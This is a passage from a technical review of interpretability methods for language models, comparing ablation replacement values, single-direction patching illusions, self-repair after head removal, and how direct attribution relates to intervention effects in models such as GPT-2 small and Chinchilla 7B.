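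| Optimal | The original prompt's information | A value tuned to the task and the readout |

The last entry is a drawback of the method. The constant minimises KL divergence over the entire vocabulary, so it is tailored to that readout. A constant trained to preserve the logit difference between Mary and John could be different and could lead to a different ranking of components.

### Six replacements on one task

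Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the name task, one at a time. For each ablation method, they ranked the 156 components by damage and compared the ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. For the median component, the table also gives the share of the measured damage that remains under optimal ablation. "Counterfactual mean" is the average over prompts with unrelated names.

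| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Share remaining under optimal ablation | Mean damage (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

For the median component, zero ablation does nine times as much damage as the best constant, resampling nearly six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. Mean and resample ablation rank the components about equally well by this standard, although resampling does more damage. A method can therefore exaggerate the effects without changing their order very much, but zero ablation exaggerates them and also changes their order a lot.

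The comparison uses counterfactual ablation as the standard because the true ranking is unknown and Li and Janson consider this the best of the earlier methods. In the last two rows, counterfactual and optimal ablation nearly agree on the median component, but the mean damage is more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation. A minority of components must account for most of that gap, and components with large effects are the ones researchers pick out for further study. A rank correlation over all 156 components also doesn't show whether two methods agree on the top ten.

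The replacement value can also affect whether researchers judge a whole circuit to be close to the best available. Li and Janson represented GPT-2 small as 32,491 connections between components and searched for small sets of connections that reproduce its predictions on the name task. Under optimal ablation, the best set did 29% less damage than Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit of the same size. Under the other replacements they tested, sets smaller than that circuit did 84% to 85% less damage than it did.

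Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since careful manual work presumably found the important parts. The argument is reasonable but partly circular. A trained constant may also compensate for parts that a circuit lacks. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation can activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task. They also note that some components may have no neutral value. If a component always carries a strong, specific signal, any constant will pass incorrect information to the layers that read it.

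They applied the same idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using a trained constant on the subject tokens where Meng and colleagues used noise. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The peak is higher with the constant partly because they trained a separate constant for each restored component to bring the probability as close as possible to its clean value. This training cannot explain the lower scores in the middle layers, which suggest that noise produces small apparent effects across layers that contribute little.

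### Where zero and mean ablation agree

If a component's average output is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares how much the two methods reduce several language models' accuracy in telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The reductions from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose units had tiny mean activations. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero.

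GPT-2 is thus an unusually bad case for zero ablation, and the nine-fold exaggeration on the name task may not carry over to other models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar results with zero and mean ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference within the variation between runs. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Even in GPT-2 small, the top-ranked component can stay the same across replacement values. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's MLP ranked first on factual recall, scored by logit difference, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the activation from a matched prompt.

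A small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, shows that the two methods can have opposite effects when applied to the same head. One person ran it on a home computer in their spare time. The readout was the activity of a feature that responded when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. The feature was found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 (L12H3) reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%. The zeroing result alone would have suggested a simple link between the head and the feature.

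The most likely explanation is that the feature depends on the head's average output and very little on its contribution to a particular prompt. Zeroing the head would then weaken the feature even though the head carries no information that the feature uses. But the experiment covers one layer of one model, with artificial sequences, and the effect sizes come from a single training run. It also did not include resample ablation, which might have helped to settle the question. Ablating head 6 reduced another feature by about 30% with both methods, so the methods do not always disagree.

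Zero ablation is still useful for measuring what happens when heads are switched off completely. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately uses it this way on groups of heads, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the group under that condition. Mean ablation had often failed to separate the groups being compared. Zero ablation also makes sense for someone who wants to delete heads to make a model smaller. However, its effect does not measure how much information a head supplies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model but uses it for its main experiments, and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

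### Patching one direction at a time

A replacement can also mislead when every number in it comes from a real prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation along a single direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p and p′ are the positions of the original and the donor activation along it, then

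patched activation = original activation + (p′ − p) · v

They used the name task to look for the signal that determines whether the Name Movers avoid the first or the second name. Their pairs of prompts differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to train a direction so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the order had changed. A successful patch makes the model predict John rather than Mary.

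Makelov and colleagues scored each patch in two ways. The fractional logit difference decrease is the share of the original logit difference that the patch removes, so 0% means no change and 100% means a tie between the names. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| Patched part, at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
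|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The trained MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference but changes the prediction on only one prompt in 24. Makelov and colleagues still prefer the graded score because, as Heimersheim and Nanda also argue, a component can matter without deciding the answer alone. They point out that three components with an effect this large would change the answer robustly, which assumes that the effects roughly add up. The mean logit difference in their prompts is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for Mary. Removing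 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of more than 6 to 1, so an unchanged answer is to be expected.

An average fall above 100% does not show that the model usually predicts the wrong name. They also describe it as a sign that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not, but the direction in the last row averages 111.5%, and the model predicts the wrong name only 45.1% of the time. A few prompts with very large falls can pull the average past 100%, especially prompts where the original logit difference, which is the denominator, was small. On some prompts, the model may also have predicted a token that is neither name.

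### A pathway that the model does not normally use

The trained MLP direction has a more serious problem. Patching along it removes 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the entire MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increases the difference in favor of the right name. Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to work through by hand to explain how this can happen.

The network has one input x, three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and only the third unit carries the input to it. The first unit also equals x but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*.

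We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values start at (1, 0, 1), and the donor's are (5, 0, 5). The donor is further along the mixed direction only because of its first unit, but the patch moves both units by the same amount and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the unit that carries the input. But the patch produces this output by switching on the second unit, which the network never uses.

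An MLP in GPT-2 small has plenty of room for such combinations because it has 3,072 hidden activations at each position but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore cannot affect anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lies in these dimensions, the fall in logit difference shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the corresponding test of the direction trained in the residual stream, they kept only the part that the Name Movers can read, and the effect fell from 140.7% to 127.5%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect is unlikely to reflect something the MLP had learned.

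Neither readout exposes this problem. On the name task, a researcher who counted changed predictions would have dismissed the MLP direction, but only because its effect was too small to change many answers. In GPT-2 XL, similar patches did change the answers to factual prompts, for example from Paris to Rome for the Eiffel Tower, and most of that effect also vanished without the disconnected part. A changed answer proves that the patch can control the output, but not that the model normally uses the patched direction to produce it.

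The same mechanism could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction of the MLP's hidden activations. Without the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score they reported fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This is not a defect in an editing method, since editing is meant to change the model.

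Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The definition is open to dispute, since Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no agreed account of a true explanation, and that a different choice of axes in their small network would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. An MLP might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out, in which case patching along one of them would reveal something that patching the whole MLP hides. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the argument predicts a misleading direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and it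 would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on settling the definition. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where every earlier component's contribution to that position has to pass, and checking separately which components write to a direction and which read from it.

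## Self-repair and the gap between direct and total effects

A component's measured importance also depends on how later components change when it is removed. When Wang and colleagues removed the three Name Mover heads in the name task, most of the logit difference remained, because the backup heads then copied the name more strongly. Measured by ablation alone, the Name Movers would seem hardly to matter, even though they would rank near the top by what each head adds to the output.

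### Two effects of one removal

The difference between these two conclusions is the difference between a total and a direct effect. Let Z be the component, z its activation on the prompt and z′ the replacement value. Let M stand for all the other components and m for their values in the clean run. For a readout Y,

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z)

To measure the direct effect, the researcher overwrites each later component's output with its stored clean value, so the change at Z can reach the logits only through the residual stream. The indirect effect is the change in Y when Z keeps its clean value and the later components take the values they would have had after Z was replaced.

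Suppose a head adds 2 logits to Paris relative to Rome, and removing it makes a later head add 1.5 more than usual. The direct effect of the removal on the logit difference is −2, the indirect effect is +1.5 and the total effect is −0.5. Ignoring the final normalisation, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect on the logit scale, but not on the probability scale. If Paris starts 3 logits ahead of Rome and no other token matters, the direct effect on its probability is −0.22, the indirect effect is +0.04 and the total effect is −0.03. The later head offsets 75% of the direct loss in logit difference but 87% of the direct loss in probability, because probability saturates near 1.

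Direct effects on a logit can be calculated without freezing anything. The method, direct logit attribution, projects a component's output onto the vector that the final matrix uses to score the answer token (its unembedding vector):

direct contribution to token t = (o / σ) · G · u(t)

Here o is the component's output at the last position, σ is the normalisation factor of the final residual stream, G is a set of learned scaling weights and u(t) is the unembedding vector of token t. A single run of the model gives this contribution for every component. With σ fixed at its clean value, the contribution equals the direct effect of zero ablation with the sign reversed, and researchers often call the contribution itself the direct effect. For other replacement values, they have to subtract the replacement's contribution, which is usually close to zero if the replacement comes from an unrelated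 prompt.

Only components at the last token can have a direct effect on the prediction of the next token. Anything computed at an earlier token has to reach the last one through an attention head, so direct logit attribution assigns it no effect.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. They calculated the direct contribution of each of the 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs at the last token, then ablated the same layer with activations from 15 other prompts to measure its total effect.

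Ablating a layer was expected to give larger values than measuring its direct effect alone, since ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave smaller values. The two measures also had a low correlation in all but the late layers, which have few layers after them that could respond to the ablation.

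To find out why, they recalculated the direct contributions of all later layers after each ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer made up for part of the lost contribution. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Several late MLPs also lowered the score of the leading token in the intact model, but lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

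The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in later layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 1 logit would have a total effect of only about 0.3. When attention layer 23 was ablated, its direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of compensation with an output y = x + f, where x is an early component and f is a later one that responds to it. Under *erasure*, f always equals −x, so y is zero whether or not x is present. Under *self-repair*, f is zero while x works normally and supplies the missing value when x is gone. Ablating x has no total effect in either case, so a total effect of zero can't show whether x normally provides the whole output, as in self-repair, or never influences it, as in erasure.

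Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B compensates for ablations even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. The experiment does not identify which heads within a layer compensate, and it covers only factual prompts.

### Single heads and the final normalisation

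Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined individual heads on ordinary text. They ablated heads in several families of open models, using up to a million tokens per model, and scored the logit of the actual next token. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest.

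Self-repair varied widely around the average. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the original direct effect on another, so ablating the head improved the prediction there. Some heads had large direct effects that were almost unrelated to the loss from ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation but identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

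One is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no other later component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

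If the original logit is 15 and the ratio is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale is therefore enough to produce the loss of 0.2 in the example above. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

This part of self-repair depends heavily on the readout. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from a constant bias in some models. If a rival token has a logit of 14, it gains 0.28 while the correct token gains 0.30, so the repair measured by logit difference is only 0.02. Rescaling alone can't change which token greedy decoding selects. Under sampling, it has the same effect as lowering the temperature by about 2%.

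Rushing and Nanda put normalisation's contribution to self-repair at roughly 30%, but describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

The other mechanism is the removal of erasure, which they traced to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the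 tokens where repair was greatest.

Ablation can still be useful for finding circuits despite these findings. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so ablation may still identify them even if it misestimates their effects by a large proportion. The risk of missing a component is greater when its importance is borderline, and in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

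### Removing the primary heads first

If a backup does little until another component fails, ablating it in the intact model will not reveal it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore remove a known set of primary components first. They then ablate each remaining component and measure how much its effect has grown:

growth = (size of its effect with the primary set removed) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

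The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect this measure, and the researcher doesn't need to specify the right answer to compute it.

The method was tested on GPT-2 small with the name task. The primary set was the three Name Movers, and Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backups among the other 141 heads. Removing the Name Movers lowered the mean logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. These mean differences correspond to odds for the correct name of about 13 to 1 before the removal and 10 to 1 after it.

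The table gives the method's ROC-AUC for four replacement values. ROC-AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gaussian replacement draws random values with the same mean and spread as the head's activations.

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
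| Growth after removing the Name Movers | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The lowest score for growth is well above the highest score for ordinary ablation, so the advantage does not depend on the replacement value. However, the choice of which heads to remove first matters. Gong and colleagues selected sixteen other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and removing these gave a mean score of only 0.40.

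Despite the high score over 141 heads, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads with zero ablation. To test whether the top eight took part in the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and froze those eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. This reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. The selected heads therefore support the answer after the removal, even though half of them are not known backups.

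Normalisation does not explain these backups. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the score under zero ablation rose to 0.983.

The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their direct effects after removing the Name Movers. Repeating that measurement gives a higher score of 0.971. The evidence from other mechanisms is much weaker. Growth correlated positively with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a primary set to start from, so it can extend a known circuit but can't find one from scratch.

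### Repair or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later component that compensates for an ablated one was already responding to it in the intact model, often by opposing it, and that ablation merely removes what it was responding to. Most descriptions of self-repair suggest instead that a backup becomes active in response to damage.

In the study, models judge whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the attribute it asserts, and the readout is the mean logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's. In each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

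They then treat any replacement value v for a core neuron as a dose of the signal that separates the two statements. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on the prompt and a(x′) its activation on the partner,

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it its value on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes it past its value on the false one. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the existing signal. Mean ablation gives this pair a dose of 0 if the dataset mean is 4. But if the mean is 4.2 and another pair has activations of 4.1 on the true statement and 3.9 on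 the false one, the dose on that true statement is +2. Ablating with a fixed value therefore applies a different, unknown dose to every pair.

Ahmad and colleagues set the dose deliberately and measured how a later unit r contributed to the verdict at each one. Its contribution is the fall in the readout when they replace its activation with the one it would have on the partner statement at the matching dose. They fitted

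contribution of r at dose λ = own + γλ

A negative slope γ means that r contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and such a unit is called a counterweight. A positive slope means that r passes the signal on. Of the 81 later directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion is specific to this sample, because the directions were selected for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

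The main evidence against a backup that switches on is that the response is close to linear. A switch's response should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, whereas a standing connection should respond in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the unit's response range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

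This is good evidence for a gradual response on average, but it doesn't rule out switches. The fits use averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly, its average response would also be a straight line. Separating the two explanations would require examining individual prompts. Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves could also fit the intermediate doses.

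A unit with a negative slope can also support the answer in the intact model. With own = 0.8 and γ = −0.3, a unit contributes 0.5 at full dose and 0.8 at zero dose. It supports the answer throughout and contributes more when the core does less, so most people would call it a backup. The eight known backups in the experiment by Gong and colleagues fit this description as a group, since their direct contribution was already positive before the Name Movers were removed. The opposition account therefore applies best to units that start with a negative contribution, such as the erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda described.

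The proposals are more similar than they first appear. Rushing and Nanda had already warned that apparent repair might be a by-product of other mechanisms. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more of the Name Movers, and that the backups leave traces in the intact model. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how closely their output sizes varied with those of the Name Movers gave a score of 0.93. The capacity to compensate can therefore exist before the removal, even if it has a large effect on the answer only afterward.

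Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate of around 30%. Part of the gap may come from the readout, because Ahmad and colleagues scored a difference between logits, in which most of the rescaling cancels, whereas Rushing and Nanda scored a single logit. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question at one answer position, so it remains open whether their result holds for generative tasks.

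### When attribution predicts an intervention

Self-repair is only one reason a ranking by direct contribution can differ from a ranking by intervention. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two rankings in reward models, which give each reply a single score and guide the training of other language models. This score is a projection of the final residual stream onto one vector, so direct attribution works as it does for a token's logit.

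Nadaf calculated the contribution of each attention layer and MLP in two 8-billion-parameter models, each with 64 such components. Nadaf then patched each component, replacing its activations on a preferred reply with those from a rejected one. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the patching effects, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

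| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The rankings disagreed somewhat in Skywork and were almost unrelated in ArmoRM. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, while the first two MLPs and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects.

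Each correlation comes from a single pair of replies, and this comparison rests on six tests, although the study used about 695 pairs per model elsewhere. Nadaf acknowledges that the individual figures describe particular examples but considers the overall conclusion robust. Six tests are enough to show that the rankings can disagree badly, but too few to estimate how often.

Nadaf explains the gap between attribution and patching by suggesting that other pathways compensate when a late MLP is patched. That can't be true of the last MLP, because only the normalisation follows it. Differences in what the two methods measure may matter more. Patching compares two replies, so a component that adds the same amount to both can contribute a lot and still show no patching effect. Patching also replaced activations at every token, while attribution counted only the output at the last one. Patching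 therefore favours early layers, where replacing all activations is almost like replacing the reply itself.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) obtained much better agreement with a different score, which measures how strongly a component's output influences later components. For later attention layers, the score is the spread that the output produces in the values that determine which tokens a head attends to. For later MLPs, it is the size of the input that the output supplies to their neurons. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

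In Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. The tests were coarse, with about five components per layer, so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers a layer's correlation from 1 to 0.9. Chen and colleagues also chose the components to cover the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than randomly chosen ones.

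These results do not contradict Nadaf's, because whether a score agrees with an ablation depends on whether both target the same causal path. The knockout cut only the connections that the score was designed to measure and left the component's direct path to the output intact. Its results show that a score for influence on later components can predict an indirect effect, while Nadaf tested whether a direct contribution could predict a total effect.

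Chen and colleagues also found a limit to tracing contributions through GPT-2 small on the name task. First-layer components scored high even on prompts without a repeated name, where the task was absent, while the components of the known circuit mostly scored lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act like a bias term, contributing much the same on every prompt. Such a component would rank high by attribution but low under any patch between two similar prompts.

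### From the two effects to the written answer

Neither the direct nor the total effect determines the text by itself, because greedy decoding also depends on how far the answer leads the other tokens. In the following example, Paris leads Rome by 3 logits and no other token is close. Each row shows the result of removing one head from the intact model.

| Head removed | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | Remaining lead | Greedy answer |
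|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the last token, with a backup | −2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | Paris |
| B, at the last token, without a backup | −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | Paris |
| C, at an earlier token | 0 | −4 | −4 | −1 | Rome |

Heads A and B have the same large direct effect, and removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. For A, the main reason is self-repair, though Paris would still lead by 1 logit without it. For B, Paris's lead is large enough to survive the removal. Head C adds nothing directly to either city's logit, but later heads depend on its information to select the right city.

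The Duplicate Token heads in the name task work like C, because they act at the second "John" and can affect the prediction at the end of the prompt only through later heads. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, where early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

If the effects of A and B add, removing both leaves Paris ahead by 0.5. Removing A's backup as well puts Rome ahead by 1, and the model writes Rome. If the backup contributes nothing while A is present, its direct and total effects in the intact model are both zero, yet removing it changes the answer once A and B are gone. Testing components one at a time would not reveal this under any readout, including the generated text.

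In a longer answer, later tokens can also attend to what a head writes at the current position, so a head with no effect on the next token may still change a later word. Neither direct logit attribution at the first answer token nor the total effect on that token's logit includes this influence.

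## Ablations that change confidence but not the answer

Ablating an attention head that supports "Paris" can lower the probability of "Paris" but still leave it above that of "Rome". Experiments on real models also show confidence changing while the answer stays the same, but faulty code, too few prompts or a poor control can distort the result.

### Accuracy at 0% and at 99.5%

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt gives four random words and repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition prompts.

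Accuracy on arithmetic was zero, so no ablation could lower it. Accuracy on copying was 99.5%, and an ablation could lower it only by making another word more probable than the correct one. The log-probability of the correct answer can fall in both tasks. It averaged −7.44 on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying, where the average corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.41 on average, which would reduce a probability of 0.44 to 0.29. The correct word would still rank first unless another word had a probability above 0.29. Huang does not report accuracy after ablation, so the experiment shows that accuracy could miss the effect, but not that it did.

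Graded scores also need fewer prompts. The estimate of 0.41 came from 100 prompts and had a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.47. They can even rule out a changed answer, as *ProvenAI* (2026) proves for experiments that remove part of a model's context. Suppose the model gives its chosen token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below one half. If the removal changes that token, then

KL divergence ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

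For a token with a probability of 0.9, the bound is 0.32, so greedy decoding still picks the same token if the divergence is smaller than that. The converse fails, and the proof includes a case in which the divergence is about 0.092 and the top token stays the same.

However, a score that can always change does not always measure the task. Guessing uniformly among the 39 possible sums would give the correct sum a log-probability of about −3.7. GPT-2 gives it −7.44, which is about a fortieth of the probability. A change in this score may reflect how much probability the model gives to numbers in general, and have little to do with addition.

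### Five heads and their controls

The largest of 144 measured effects will usually be an overestimate, because picking the top heads favours those that happened to score high on the prompts used. Huang therefore chose the five heads using half of the copying prompts and measured their effect on the other half. The heads ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974. Three of the selected heads were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last.

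The table compares their average effect with that of 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets, which contain the same number of other heads from each layer.

| Heads | Mean fall in log-probability | Range of the middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set matched the selected heads. Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, so this result does not show what would happen if all five were removed together.

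The result also doesn't show that the heads are specialised for copying. Huang tested this by subtracting each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. Removing the selected heads lowered the copying score by 0.139 more than the arithmetic score, which fell by about 0.27. Roughly 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had a difference at least that large.

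The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where the selected heads had a difference of 0.492 and no random set reached that value. In GPT-2 small, the selected heads may be important for processing any text. The arithmetic task is a weak test of whether their role is specific, because the model can't do arithmetic. Huang also used only zero ablation, to which GPT-2 is unusually sensitive.

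### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang's audit began with an existing program that did not remove single heads at all. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the output of an attention layer as a sum over its heads:

attention output = g₁h₁W₁ + g₂h₂W₂ + … + gₙhₙWₙ

Here hᵢ is the result head i computes, Wᵢ is the part of the layer's output projection that applies to it, and gᵢ is a switch that removes head i when set to 0, without changing the other terms.

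The faulty program zeroed a slice of the layer's output, as wide as one head, after the layer had summed the heads' contributions. Every number in that slice could include contributions from all the heads. Suppose a layer has two heads with results 3 and 1, and its projection writes their sum to one channel and their difference to another. The output is (4, 2). Removing the first head should leave the second head's contribution, (1, −1). Zeroing the first channel instead leaves (0, 2), which deletes part of the second head's contribution and keeps part of the first's.

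In GPT-2 small, the effects from the faulty and corrected programs had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty version still produces a full ranking, so its results look normal under any readout. Checking that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers before the projection can catch the error. Huang found the fault in one program, so the finding doesn't show how common it is in published work.

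### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some components affect confidence almost exclusively. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). These neurons have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly, because they write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

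Their output still increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks the logits. This spreads the probability more evenly across tokens and leaves their order nearly unchanged. The rescaling that contributes to self-repair enlarges the logits instead.

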